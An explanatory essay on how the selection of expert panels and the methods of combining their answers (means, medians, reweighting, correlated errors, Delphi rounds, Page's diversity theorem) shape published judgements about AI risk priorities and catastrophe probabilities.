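# How the choice of experts shapes judgements of AI risk priorities

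## How an expert panel is assembled and its answers combined

Expert elicitation means collecting specialists' judgements by a set procedure, often as probabilities, on questions where data are scarce. Governments, research institutes and forecasting organisations use it to work out which risks from artificial intelligence (AI) matter most and how likely they are. The panel is the group of people who answer. The aggregate is the single figure that represents the whole panel, such as an average or the share of members who chose an option.

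The choice of panel members can decide the result. In a hypothetical field, every security researcher worries most about cyberattacks and every labour economist worries most about unemployment. Two organisers each ask ten of these experts to name the AI risk that worries them most. One recruits from the programme of a security conference, gets seven security researchers and three economists, and reports that cyberattacks come first. The other recruits from the membership list of an economics association, gets three security researchers and seven economists, and reports that unemployment comes first. The results differ only because the organisers recruited from different lists. Real professions are much less uniform, so real panels usually differ by less, but recruitment can affect their results in the same way.

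### Why ask experts, and for what

Asking experts for their judgement is normally a fallback. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reserves it for cases where published studies and raw data are missing or inadequate (*Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment*, 2014). AI catastrophe is an extreme case, because there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency, and regulators will have to make decisions without that record. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who has written a good deal on the method, still warns against treating it as a cheap replacement for research (*Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, slide 3).

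For some questions, nobody may have the expertise a panel needs. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the paper behind Morgan's talk, separates topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, add that more training or discussion cannot make up for knowledge that does not exist. The same problem may affect AI forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that AI researchers know the systems well but have no track record of predicting when machines will match people across most valuable work. A panel's number is therefore better read as a summary of informed opinion than as a measurement.

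People who commission panels also tend to run together three requests: for a probability, for a ranking of concerns, and for advice on policy.

A probability, such as a 10% chance that AI causes some defined harm by 2030, is a claim about the world that somebody can check in 2030. A ranking of concerns is less definite, because one expert may put a risk first because it is likely, another because it would be severe, and another because hardly anyone is working on it. Policy advice depends on all of these considerations, and also on what a measure would cost and what the adviser is willing to give up. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but disagree about what to do, since they weigh security against innovation differently. In European food safety, EFSA assesses the risks and the European Commission makes most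 of the decisions about managing them. AI panels rarely separate these jobs, so a headline about the experts' "top priority" could rest on a probability, a ranking of concerns or policy advice.

### Where people get in and where they drop out

The first step is to define "expert". John Baker and colleagues (2006), in *How expert are the experts?*, complained that health researchers use the word heavily but seldom discuss how to apply it. A hypothetical case in EFSA's guidance shows how much the definition can matter. Contaminated food arrives at the border, and the assessors want to know how much the bacteria will have multiplied by the time someone eats it. The organisers conclude that the people who transport, inspect and process the food know more than a microbiologist about what matters here, which is mostly temperature and delay. Similarly, a bank's fraud investigator may have more to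 offer on AI-enabled scams than a professor of machine learning.

Organisers then turn the definition into selection criteria. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 experts, accepted either work experience or research contributions. EFSA advises separating essential criteria from desirable ones and avoiding a profile so narrow that it excludes too many candidates. It treats statistical skill as only desirable because organisers can teach it.

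The organisers next choose a sampling frame, the list or pool from which they invite people. An early survey shows the effect of this choice unusually clearly. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent the same questionnaire to four lists. They asked people to assume that machines will someday do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

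| List | Replies | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |

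The highest figure is four times the lowest. This gap seems more likely to reflect participants' existing interest in the subject than the divide between "theoretical" and "technical" groups that Müller and Bostrom describe. By their own account, the vast majority of those at the general-intelligence conferences did technical work, and people who travel to a meeting about human-level AI, one of them devoted to its risks, probably take the subject seriously already. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was asking, and they replied far more often than the Greek researchers did. The gap may therefore come partly from who was on each list and partly from who replied, and the survey cannot separate the two effects.

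Practical concerns such as money also affect who is invited. The organisers of one air-pollution panel that Knol and colleagues describe chose only experts based in Europe, to save on travel. That panel had 12 members, which is about normal. Practitioners told Knol and colleagues that having fewer than six experts leaves the result open to doubt and that the benefit of adding more tails off after twelve. AI surveys are often much larger, but they mostly use online forms instead of the long interviews used with smaller panels.

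Self-selection occurs when people with a particular interest or view are more likely to volunteer or answer. Nonresponse bias is the error that results if those who did not respond would have answered differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports both problems in its own survey. About 180 people chose to attend a Harvard talk with a provocative title about AI and existential risk, and only some of them completed the survey. People may also decline for more ordinary reasons. Knol and colleagues report that when researchers sought regulators for a panel on genetically modified crops, some were too busy and some felt uncomfortable criticising another agency's risk assessment.

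A low response rate biases a result if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and the organisers usually can't find out whether they do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which P(doom) is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, had 111 participants and an estimated response rate of 10%. Its author suspected that people already interested in AI safety were more likely to answer, and so split the sample into academia, industry and AI safety. The split helps if safety researchers are overrepresented in the whole sample, but it doesn't correct the bias within a group, such as when academics who worry about AI are more likely to reply than those who don't.

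Some people who start a survey don't finish it. In that same survey, 87 of the 111 reached the final third. The survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* drew 1,564 responses, and the organisers kept 1,302 after removing duplicates, empty forms and anything completed in under two minutes. 1,105 people rated the severity of at least one risk, and 738 answered the question on how to govern risks, so the Forum's findings on severity and governance come from different sets of people. In a study with several rounds, people also drop out between rounds, which matters most if those who leave disagree with the rest.

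In some surveys, each respondent sees only some of the questions. When the World Economic Forum asked what each risk might trigger, it showed each respondent ten risks drawn at random from 33. Random assignment reduces precision somewhat but favours nobody. *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll on research priorities in AI reliability and security, instead asked experts to answer only on their own specialities. Specialists know more about their topics, but this method gives each topic its own small panel of people who thought it important enough to work on. A comparison between topics is then partly a comparison between those panels.

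### The usual routes onto a panel

Publication and citation lists are easy to defend because anyone can repeat the search. But they miss experts who publish little, such as company engineers, civil servants and auditors. They also miss young researchers, because citations take decades to accumulate. Müller and Bostrom had to remove dead authors from their list of the 100 most cited, and they note that the remaining authors were older than the average academic and that the United States was strongly represented. A date limit helps. *Different roles of electromagnetic field experts when giving policy advice* looked for the 50 most published authors on electromagnetic fields and health, but counted only work from 2003 to 2013.

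Selecting experts by conference authorship brings in newer researchers, but only from the fields the conference serves. A list from machine-learning conferences will include few lawyers, economists or sociologists. It may also be skewed in its views on risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that career choice could lower AI researchers' estimates of danger, presumably because people who think a technology may be catastrophic are less inclined to build it. It also says that a better grasp of the technical difficulties could raise the estimates, so the net direction isn't obvious.

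Employer lists can be used to find people at AI companies, ministries and think tanks whom a citation search would miss. The Forecasting Research Institute draws some members of its monthly AI forecasting panel from leading companies and policy organisations. However, employer lists miss independent researchers and people at small or obscure organisations, and staff may hesitate to say things that would embarrass their employer. If many experts come from one institution, its prevailing view can strongly influence the panel's results, which is why two of the panels in Knol and colleagues included no more than one expert per organisation.

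Nomination relies on experts to know who the other experts are. In snowball sampling, existing participants recruit new ones. The organisers of the air-pollution panel used a more structured version. They asked people who had written at least two peer-reviewed papers on the subject to nominate experts, then invited those with the most nominations. Both methods favour well-connected people over outsiders. A search that starts from one school of thought will probably stay close to it, since people tend to nominate colleagues whose work they read and respect.

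With an open call, anyone who sees the announcement can answer. With self-nomination, people put their own names forward and the organisers can still screen them. Both methods can reach people in places like Nairobi or Hanoi who are on no organiser's list, but they favour people with time and strong feelings about the subject. They also make the response rate unknowable, because nobody can count how many people saw the call. A closed survey can have the same problems if people forward the link. The *Expert Survey* team got 53 replies, fewer than they wanted despite wide outreach, and thought some respondents might have got the link from colleagues.

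Choosing experts by public prominence is the least formal of these routes. The organiser invites people who come to mind because they appear in the news or have large followings online. This misses specialists who do not post, whose employers forbid it, or who write in a language the organiser cannot read.

Most organisers combine several routes, hoping that each will reach people the others miss. This sometimes works, but almost every route above leads easily to a famous professor at a large laboratory, while a junior analyst at a provincial regulator is hard to find except through the open call.

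### Delphi rounds

Some organisers survey their experts once, while others run a Delphi study, in which they survey the same experts in several rounds. The experts first answer alone, often giving reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, with names removed, and each expert may revise their answer or keep it. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method's core features (repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction) to work that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963.

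Anonymity is meant to stop senior or forceful members from swaying the others. The rounds also clear up disagreements that arise only because members read a question differently. However, people with unusual views may move towards the middle merely because they see they are outnumbered. Members of the air-pollution panel gave ratings, discussed them openly, and then rated again. They explained each change, and the organisers attributed most changes to new arguments or a clearer question. Knol and colleagues concede that some peer pressure probably remained.

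Adding more rounds does not correct an unbalanced panel. If seven of the ten members study security, security researchers will have written most of the reasons that everyone reads before round two, and any members who move towards the middle of the group's answers will be moving towards the security researchers' views.

### Turning many answers into one

Suppose five experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The mean is 15.6%, and the median, or middle answer, is 5%. If the expert who said 60% is replaced by one who says 12%, the mean falls to 6% but the median stays at 5%. Including one very worried person on the panel can therefore change the mean a lot. The median is steadier, but it doesn't distinguish between 12% and 60% here, which loses important information if the outlier is right.

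Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines able to do most human jobs exist. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could not choose a year in the past but could choose one as late as 5000, so very late answers raised the mean with no equally early ones to offset them. Both figures exclude the seven people who answered "never", because that answer cannot be averaged with years.

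When experts rank risks, organisers often report the share of the panel who placed each risk in their top three. This measure is simple to explain and needs no probabilities, but it ignores ranks below third. A risk that every member ranks fourth therefore scores zero, while one that a quarter of them place in their top three looks like a leading concern.

The choice among such measures can move AI a long way up or down a list. When the World Economic Forum asked respondents to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came eighth of 33, with 4% of the choices. It came thirtieth when risks were ranked by average severity over two years, and fifth when they were ranked over ten years. The questions and time spans also differed, so the way the answers were combined can't explain all of the difference in rank. The Forum also suggests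 that respondents may have counted some of AI's dangers under other headings, such as misinformation or war.

Organisers must also decide how much weight to give each answer. Weighting all answers equally gives the most influence to whichever group replied most. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the mean estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe was 18% across all 170 replies, 72 of which came from the general-intelligence conferences. The mean falls to 14% if the four lists of people surveyed count equally. It falls to about 12% if each list is weighted by its number of members, on the generous assumption that members who didn't reply agreed with those who did. Adjusting answers so that a panel matches a chosen population is called reweighting. It requires someone to decide what the right population is, and there is no census of AI experts.

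Another option is to give more weight to people who do better on test questions whose answers only the organisers know. Knol and colleagues report that analysts used 12 such questions on a panel about bacteria in chicken processing, and that one of their performance-based schemes did clearly better than the others. It is hard to think of test questions that resemble questions about AI catastrophes.

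### Accuracy and legitimacy

Knol and colleagues observe that the choice of experts affects both an elicitation's findings and whether the wider community accepts them. These two considerations can favour different panels.

A panel is accurate if its answers match what happens. Probabilities are usually tested for calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events a panel calls 10% likely should occur. Someone who cared only about accuracy might fill a panel with superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, whatever their profession or country. Methodologists in other fields tend to prefer subject experts. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, for example, recommends people with knowledge of the subject over people with training in probability and statistics. However, it also found little empirical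 evidence for almost any of the available methods, so this recommendation is only weakly supported.

Legitimacy means that the people affected have good reason to accept the panel as a fair body to judge the matter. It depends on things like an open selection procedure, freedom from conflicts of interest, and whether those who bear the risks have a voice. It is much of the reason the United Nations looks for a balance of regions and genders on its scientific panel on AI. Legitimacy and accuracy do not guarantee each other. For example, a panel of twelve brilliant forecasters from one city could be accurate and still have no standing to tell the rest of the world which risks to tolerate.

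How much accuracy and diversity should each count depends on what the panel is asked to produce. For a probability, accuracy is almost all that matters, since the event will happen or not regardless of who predicted it. Policy advice involves choosing whose losses matter, and a good forecasting record gives nobody a special right to make that choice. Rankings of concerns fall between the two, which is partly why people argue about them so much. Diversity can also improve accuracy when the added members know something the others don't.

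A diverse list of experts can also lend authority without showing that those experts had much influence. *WHO and artificial intelligence* examined the World Health Organization's exercises in anticipating future technology. It found that the organisation appeared as the anonymous author of the documents, while lists of the experts involved, whom it described as diverse in age, gender and location, reinforced its claims to authority and legitimacy. The study could not establish which of those experts' ideas survived each stage.

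## What selection and small numbers do to a panel's answer

### Who holds the seats

A panel's average is made up of the averages of the groups inside it, each weighted by the group's share of the seats:

panel mean = (share of group A × mean of group A) + (share of group B × mean of group B), and so on.

In a hypothetical field, every expert is either an optimist, who puts the chance of some AI catastrophe at 5%, or a pessimist, who puts it at 25%. If optimists hold 80% of the seats on a panel, the panel's mean is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. If each camp holds half the seats, the mean is 15%. Changing the mix of experts raises the estimate by two thirds without any new information about AI.

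The size of this effect depends on how far apart the groups are. Here the gap is 20 points, so moving a tenth of the seats from one group to the other changes the mean by two points. If the groups' estimates were 5% and 7%, going from an 80/20 panel to a 50/50 one would only move the mean from 5.4% to 6%. It is therefore worth checking that groups disagree before arguing about how many seats each should get. Answers did differ between Müller and Bostrom's four lists, so their average depended on how much each list counted.

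The median is usually steadier than the mean, but it can move much more when a panel splits into camps. If 51 optimists answer 5% and 50 pessimists answer 25%, the median is 5%. Replacing one optimist with a pessimist raises the median to 25%, but raises the mean only from 14.9% to 15.1%. Real opinions are more spread out, so a real median would usually change more gradually.

A small change in a profession's share of the seats can flip a panel's ranking, even when members of that profession disagree among themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of security researchers and 20% of labour economists put cyberattacks among their top three risks, while 30% of the security researchers and 50% of the economists put unemployment there. If security researchers hold 55% of the seats and economists hold the rest, cyberattacks lead by 42% to 39%, but if the security researchers' share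 falls to 45%, unemployment leads by 41% to 38%.

Organisers seldom see this happen because they have no second panel for comparison, but some suspect it. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which concerned two flame retardants, the organisers wrote that the combination and type of experts had "most certainly" affected the outcome.

The evenly split panel also has a mean of 15%, which none of its members believes. Morgan generally prefers to leave experts' judgements uncombined and show their range, partly because a combined distribution may represent nobody's view when experts have very different models of the science. In this example, "half say 5% and half say 25%" is more informative than "15%". But averages are often more accurate than the individual estimates that go into them, for reasons discussed below.

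### What a small panel misses

An organiser who favours nobody can still end up with a lopsided panel by chance. Suppose 10% of a field holds some view and the organiser picks members at random. The chance that nobody on a panel of 12 holds the view is 0.9¹², or 28%. For a panel of 40, it is 1.5%. A panel needs 29 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one person with the view.

Chance also affects what share of a panel names a given risk as its top concern. If a fraction *p* of the field would name that risk, the share on a random panel of *n* people will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. The table applies this formula to a risk that 20% of a hypothetical field would name.

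| Panel size | Standard error | Where roughly 95% of panels would land | Chance of missing a view that 10% hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.5 points | 0% to 42% | 28% |
| 40 | 6.3 points | 8% to 32% | 1.5% |
| 272 | 2.4 points | 15% to 25% | practically none |

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has 40 members, and the study by Saeri and colleagues included 272 experts. Neither group was chosen at random, so a margin of error based on its size leaves out any error from how its members were selected. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

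Morgan points out that most elicitations, unlike political polls, aim to cover the range of responsible judgement rather than to draw a representative sample, so the organiser should deliberately include people from every major school of thought. This deals with the 28% problem even on a panel of 12. But the share of the panel that holds a view is then no longer evidence of how common that view is. If the organiser picks three sceptics for a panel of 12 because their arguments deserve a hearing, the panel will be 25% sceptical however common scepticism is.

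Rankings are less reliable than the shares they are based on. The order of two risks depends on the difference between their shares, which is affected by chance variation in both, and a small change in the shares can reverse it. Suppose that 22% of a field considers cyberattacks the top risk and 18% chooses misinformation. A random panel of 40 would put them in the wrong order about 30% of the time and tie them another 9%. Even a panel of 272 would get the order wrong about 14% of the time.

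A long list of risks makes this worse. Suppose ten risks worry a field equally, and every expert picks two of them at random as top concerns, so that each risk's true share is 20%. On a panel of 40, the top risk would finish about 20 percentage points ahead of the bottom one on average, by chance alone. On a panel of 272, the gap would still be about eight points.

### Errors that experts share

Adding people to a panel averages out mistakes that point in different directions, but not a mistake that everyone makes. Morgan gives an example from physics, where one might expect shared mistakes to be rare. For more than two decades, the recommended range for the speed of light did not include today's best measurement, even though the physicists who set the range had presumably tried to allow for systematic error.

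The arithmetic needs one new quantity, *r*, the correlation between two experts' errors. It is 0 if one expert's error reveals nothing about the other's and 1 if they always make the same error. Suppose that each expert's error has variance *V* (the average squared size of the error, if the experts have no bias) and that every pair has the same *r*. The variance of the panel's average error is then

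*V* × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the panel grows, but *r* stays where it is. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes it as a constant price that organisers pay for correlation, however many experts they add. Experts with unrelated errors would have an average with variance *V*/*n*. Comparing the two gives the panel's effective size, meaning the number of unrelated experts who would do equally well:

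effective size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, 12 experts count as 3.8 independent experts, 40 count as 4.5, and 272 count as 4.9. A panel of any size would count as no more than five, because the formula can never exceed 1/*r*. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit in a different way. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such limits "remarkably low".

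There is some evidence that real forecasters behave like this. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) averaged more and more participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists, and found that the gains shrank quickly. A model with equally correlated errors reproduced the pattern. Correlated errors may also help explain why practitioners told Knol and colleagues that going beyond 12 experts adds little. The correlation can be well above 0.2. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, mentions earlier research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. If their errors were that closely correlated, even an unlimited number of managers would count as fewer than two independent forecasters.

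Effective size describes how well a panel estimates the truth. A random sample of 272 people is still a fairly precise guide to what a field believes, even if the field's beliefs are worth only five separate guesses about the future. Nobody knows *r* for AI catastrophes, and measuring it would require many forecasts whose outcomes are known.

Experts come to share errors by reading the same papers, training in the same departments and talking to each other. Delphi rounds, which show experts each other's answers, could add to the problem. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment in which people who saw each other's predictions gave more similar ones, which can make the group's answer worse. According to *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017), most mathematical methods for combining answers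 assume that experts are independent, so organisers often ignore this dependence.

Recruiting people who make different mistakes gets around the ceiling. Suppose two groups of experts are equally accurate, errors within each group have a correlation of 0.2, and errors in one group are unrelated to errors in the other. A 12-person panel with six people from each group has an effective size of six, which is better than a panel of 272 people from one group.

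*Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* found a milder version of this effect in three experiments. Some participants judged by intuition and others by analysis, and averages that mixed the two kinds of judgement were more accurate than averages of one kind. In the first two experiments, an intuitive judge's errors were more like another intuitive judge's than an analytical judge's. In the third, mixed crowds beat purely analytical ones even though analytical judges were more accurate individually.

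Davis-Stober and colleagues show mathematically that this trade can be worthwhile, and that the ideal newcomer's judgements run opposite to everyone else's, like an investment that does well when the others do badly. Such people are probably hard to find, and a contrarian is not the same as an expert who reliably errs in the other direction for good reasons.

### Selecting on either of two traits

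Selection can also give a panel a pattern that doesn't exist in the field. In an invented field of 1,000 experts, 100 are eminent, meaning that other researchers cite them a lot, and 100 are prominent in the media. The two traits are unrelated, so 10 people have both. An organiser invites everyone with at least one of the traits, which makes a panel of 190.

In the whole field, 10% of the eminent experts are prominent, and so are 10% of the rest. On the panel, 10 of the 100 eminent members are prominent, but so are all 90 of the others, because they would not have got in otherwise. Anyone who looked only at the panel would wrongly conclude that respected scholars avoid publicity and that famous commentators have little scholarship behind them.

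Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946. Real selection is rarely so strict, which weakens the effect. If the organiser also admits one in ten of the people with neither trait, 53% of the panel's non-eminent members are still prominent, compared with 10% of the eminent ones, even though the two traits are unrelated in the wider population.

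For AI risk, this effect may matter more when the second trait is an opinion. Suppose an organiser invites eminent researchers onto a panel and adds volunteers who came forward because they are very worried about AI. If eminence and worry are unrelated in the field, and one expert in ten has each trait, the numbers are the same as before: 10% of the eminent members are very worried, compared with all of the others. Leading scientists on the panel would be less worried than the other experts, even though no such difference exists in the field. An organiser who records how each person joined the panel can at least check for this by comparing eminent and non-eminent members who joined by the same route.

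### The cost of reweighting

An organiser who reweights a panel usually gives each member this weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the panel.

Suppose a panel of 40 has only four members from low-income countries, and the organiser wants them to represent half of the population. Each of the four gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the other 36 gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If the four give an estimate of 25% and the 36 give 5%, the unweighted mean is 7% and the reweighted mean is 15%.

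Each of the four now counts nine times as much as each of the others. If one of them changes an answer from 10% to 50%, the panel's figure moves by five points. If one of the 36 does the same, it moves by about half a point. A standard formula, usually credited to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, measures what this costs:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

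Here that comes to 40² / (4 × 5² + 36 × 0.56²), or about 14, so the 40 interviews give only as much precision as 14 equally weighted ones. For a share of 20%, the standard error rises from 6.3 points to 10.5. A panel with 20 people from each group would have needed no weights and lost no precision, so it is better to balance the panel during recruitment than to correct it with weights afterwards.

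Whether reweighting improves a panel's estimate depends on how much the groups disagree. Suppose individual answers within each group have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The panel's unweighted mean then has a standard error of 1.6 points, plus a bias of 0.4 times the gap between the groups. Reweighting removes the bias but raises the standard error to 2.6 points. This is clearly worthwhile if the groups are 20 points apart, because the bias is then eight points. If they are only two points apart, the bias is 0.8 points, and reweighting makes the estimate less reliable overall.

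No weighting scheme can show whether the four people are typical. If all four studied at the same American university, the organiser has given half the panel's vote to that university's graduates. Weights also can't represent a group with no members on the panel, because there are no answers to multiply.

### Page's identity

Most of the arithmetic so far has been about avoiding a distorted answer. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, makes a more ambitious argument, that variety makes groups more accurate. One part of his case is an exact equation. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

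crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses.

Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 6, 12 and 18. Their errors are −4, 2 and 8, so their squared errors are 16, 4 and 64, which average 28. The mean guess is 12, so the crowd's squared error is 4. The guesses are 6, 0 and 6 away from their mean, and the squares of those distances average 24. The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error minus the average squared distance from the mean, or 28 − 24 = 4.

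The equation holds for any set of numbers. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the crowd's mean, plus the difference between that mean and the truth. If we square these sums and average them, the cross terms cancel because guesses above the mean balance those below it. This leaves the variance of the guesses plus the crowd's squared error. A variance can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error never exceeds the members' average squared error.

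Page illustrates this with seven forecasts of the first dozen picks in the 2005 American football draft. The forecasters' squared errors averaged 137.3, the variance of their predictions was 102.9, and the crowd's squared error was the difference, 34.4. The best individual forecaster scored 75, so the crowd beat every individual, though Page notes that this doesn't always happen. He also argues that diversity matters "just as much as individual ability", which is a more doubtful claim.

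The two terms on the right of the equation are calculated from the same guesses, so an organiser can't usually raise one without changing the other. The true value is 10 for all the invented panels below.

| Guesses | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 18 | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| 6, 12, 18 and a newcomer at 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 6, 12, 18 and a newcomer at 16 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
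| 6, 12, 24 | 72 | 56 | 16 |

The newcomers at 4 and 16 are equally inaccurate, since each is six away from the truth. The one at 4 reduces the panel's error because the original panel was guessing too high, while the one at 16 increases it. This difference comes entirely from the variety of the guesses. In the last row, the highest guess rises from 18 to 24, and the panel's error quadruples even though the variance more than doubles.

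In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), the mathematician Álvaro Romaniega gives an example in which variance more than triples and squared error becomes over forty times as large. He criticises a lecture in which Page said that a crowd can only go badly wrong if its members are alike. The equation doesn't imply this, because a very varied crowd can be very wrong if its members are even more wrong individually. But Romaniega also quotes a later book in which Page warns against picking the most diverse team regardless of accuracy, so he and Page may disagree less than his title suggests.

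Answers can also vary simply because people guess poorly. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* compares two crowds of three people whose averages are equally close to the truth, although the variance is 116 in one crowd and 1.6 in the other. The extra variety in the first crowd only cancels out its members' larger errors. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out more generally that the equation holds whether or not diversity helps, so the equation alone can't show that diversity helps.

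When two candidates for a panel are about equally accurate, the better choice is the one whose errors differ from those of the existing members. For AI catastrophe, the organiser doesn't know how accurate either candidate is or in which direction the panel errs, so even this narrow rule requires a guess.

### Does diversity trump ability?

The other part of Page's case is about solving problems as a group. Lu Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported that a randomly chosen team beat a team of the best individual performers. Page later summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". People have used the slogan to support things as different as university admissions policies and democracy.

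The evidence began with a computer simulation that Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The simulation has 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random height from 1 to 100, and higher points represent better answers. Each simulated problem solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12, such as 4, 12 and 5. It tries each step in turn, moves whenever the new point is higher, and stops when none of its steps leads upwards. The members of a team take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can reach a higher point.

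Grim and colleagues compared the nine solvers with the best individual scores against nine chosen at random. Over 1,000 random rings, the random teams reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the best performers, and won 97.6% of the time. The best performers lost because they were too alike. On one ring, for example, all nine had both 4 and 12 among their step sizes, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

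Hong and Page also proved a theorem. As Page explains it, four conditions are enough for the random team to win almost always:

- No individual always finds the best answer.
- Everyone has some competence at the problem.
- For any answer short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
- The pool is large and the teams have more than a handful of members.

Much of the theorem's appeal is that these conditions sound mild. But Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, because it needs an extra assumption that no two answers are equally good. With that assumption, she says, the theorem becomes trivial.

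Her explanation uses a die with one face for each of six distinct problem solvers, of whom solver 1 is the best. A random team chosen by 50 throws will almost certainly include all six solvers. In 10,000 throws, solver 1 will come up far more than 50 times, so picking the best 50 results gives a team of 50 copies of solver 1. The conditions guarantee that all six together find the best answer and that solver 1 alone sometimes fails. Extra copies of solver 1 don't help, so the random team does better. This argument applies to algorithms that an organiser can copy without limit, not to an employer choosing 50 people from a pile of applications.

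Thompson also reran the simulation and found that teams with the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median of 200 random teams. If diversity explained the random teams' success, the most diverse teams should have done better than the random ones. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about. She added that the same proof, with the diversity measure renamed "hostility", would show that the members of a good team should dislike each other.

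The replies were mixed. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity and said she did not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, but he found her discussion of randomisation valuable. Grim and colleagues say the missing assumption is easy to supply, and they reject the argument from randomness. Hong and Page's measure counts two solvers as diverse if they have the same steps in a different order, so it's a poor guide to how many different steps a team has. Teams that Grim and colleagues built to cover as many step sizes as possible clearly beat the random ones.

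Romaniega sided with Thompson. He shows that under the theorem's assumptions the random team always agrees on the correct answer, which is hard to believe of any real committee. He then proves a rival theorem in which ability trumps diversity. He assumes that the able team's members never make an answer worse, that one member of the diverse team does so in one situation, and that a disagreement ends the search. His result seems to depend on its assumptions as much as Hong and Page's did.

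Thompson seems to have the stronger argument about the theorem itself, since a result that depends on unlimited copies of people has little bearing on how to select them. Her critics seem to be right about the simulation, because variety is what helps there, as long as one measures the right sort.

In the simulation, doing well on one random ring doesn't predict doing well on the next, so Grim and colleagues think the "best" solvers are better described as the luckiest. Experts should be able to carry their skill from one problem to a similar one, so Grim and colleagues smoothed the rings to give neighbouring points similar heights. Skill then carried over, and beyond a modest amount of smoothing the best performers beat the random teams, though only slightly (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting). Random teams regained the lead when there were many more step sizes to choose from. Making the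 teams smaller favoured the best performers.

Other tests are also inconclusive. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports an experiment that supported the idea when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that they provide no reliable evidence of when diverse groups do better.

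The theorem is also hard to apply to AI risk panels because, in the relay, everyone can see whether a new point is higher than the old one. If one expert changes a panel's estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 12%, nobody can check whether that is an improvement. The model fits better when a panel is listing possible accidents or looking for flaws in a proposed safeguard, because members can often recognise a good addition once somebody has suggested it. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what makes an answer better, and Romaniega objects that people reasonably disagree about this on many political questions. A panel choosing between security and innovation has the same problem.

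### When demographic variety brings different errors

Gender, age and nationality do not appear in this mathematics. Page distinguishes identity diversity, which covers such traits, from differences in how people see problems and try to solve them. He expects the two to go together often, because people's ways of thinking come from their training, work and life experience. But that is an empirical claim, and it may hold for some questions but not others.

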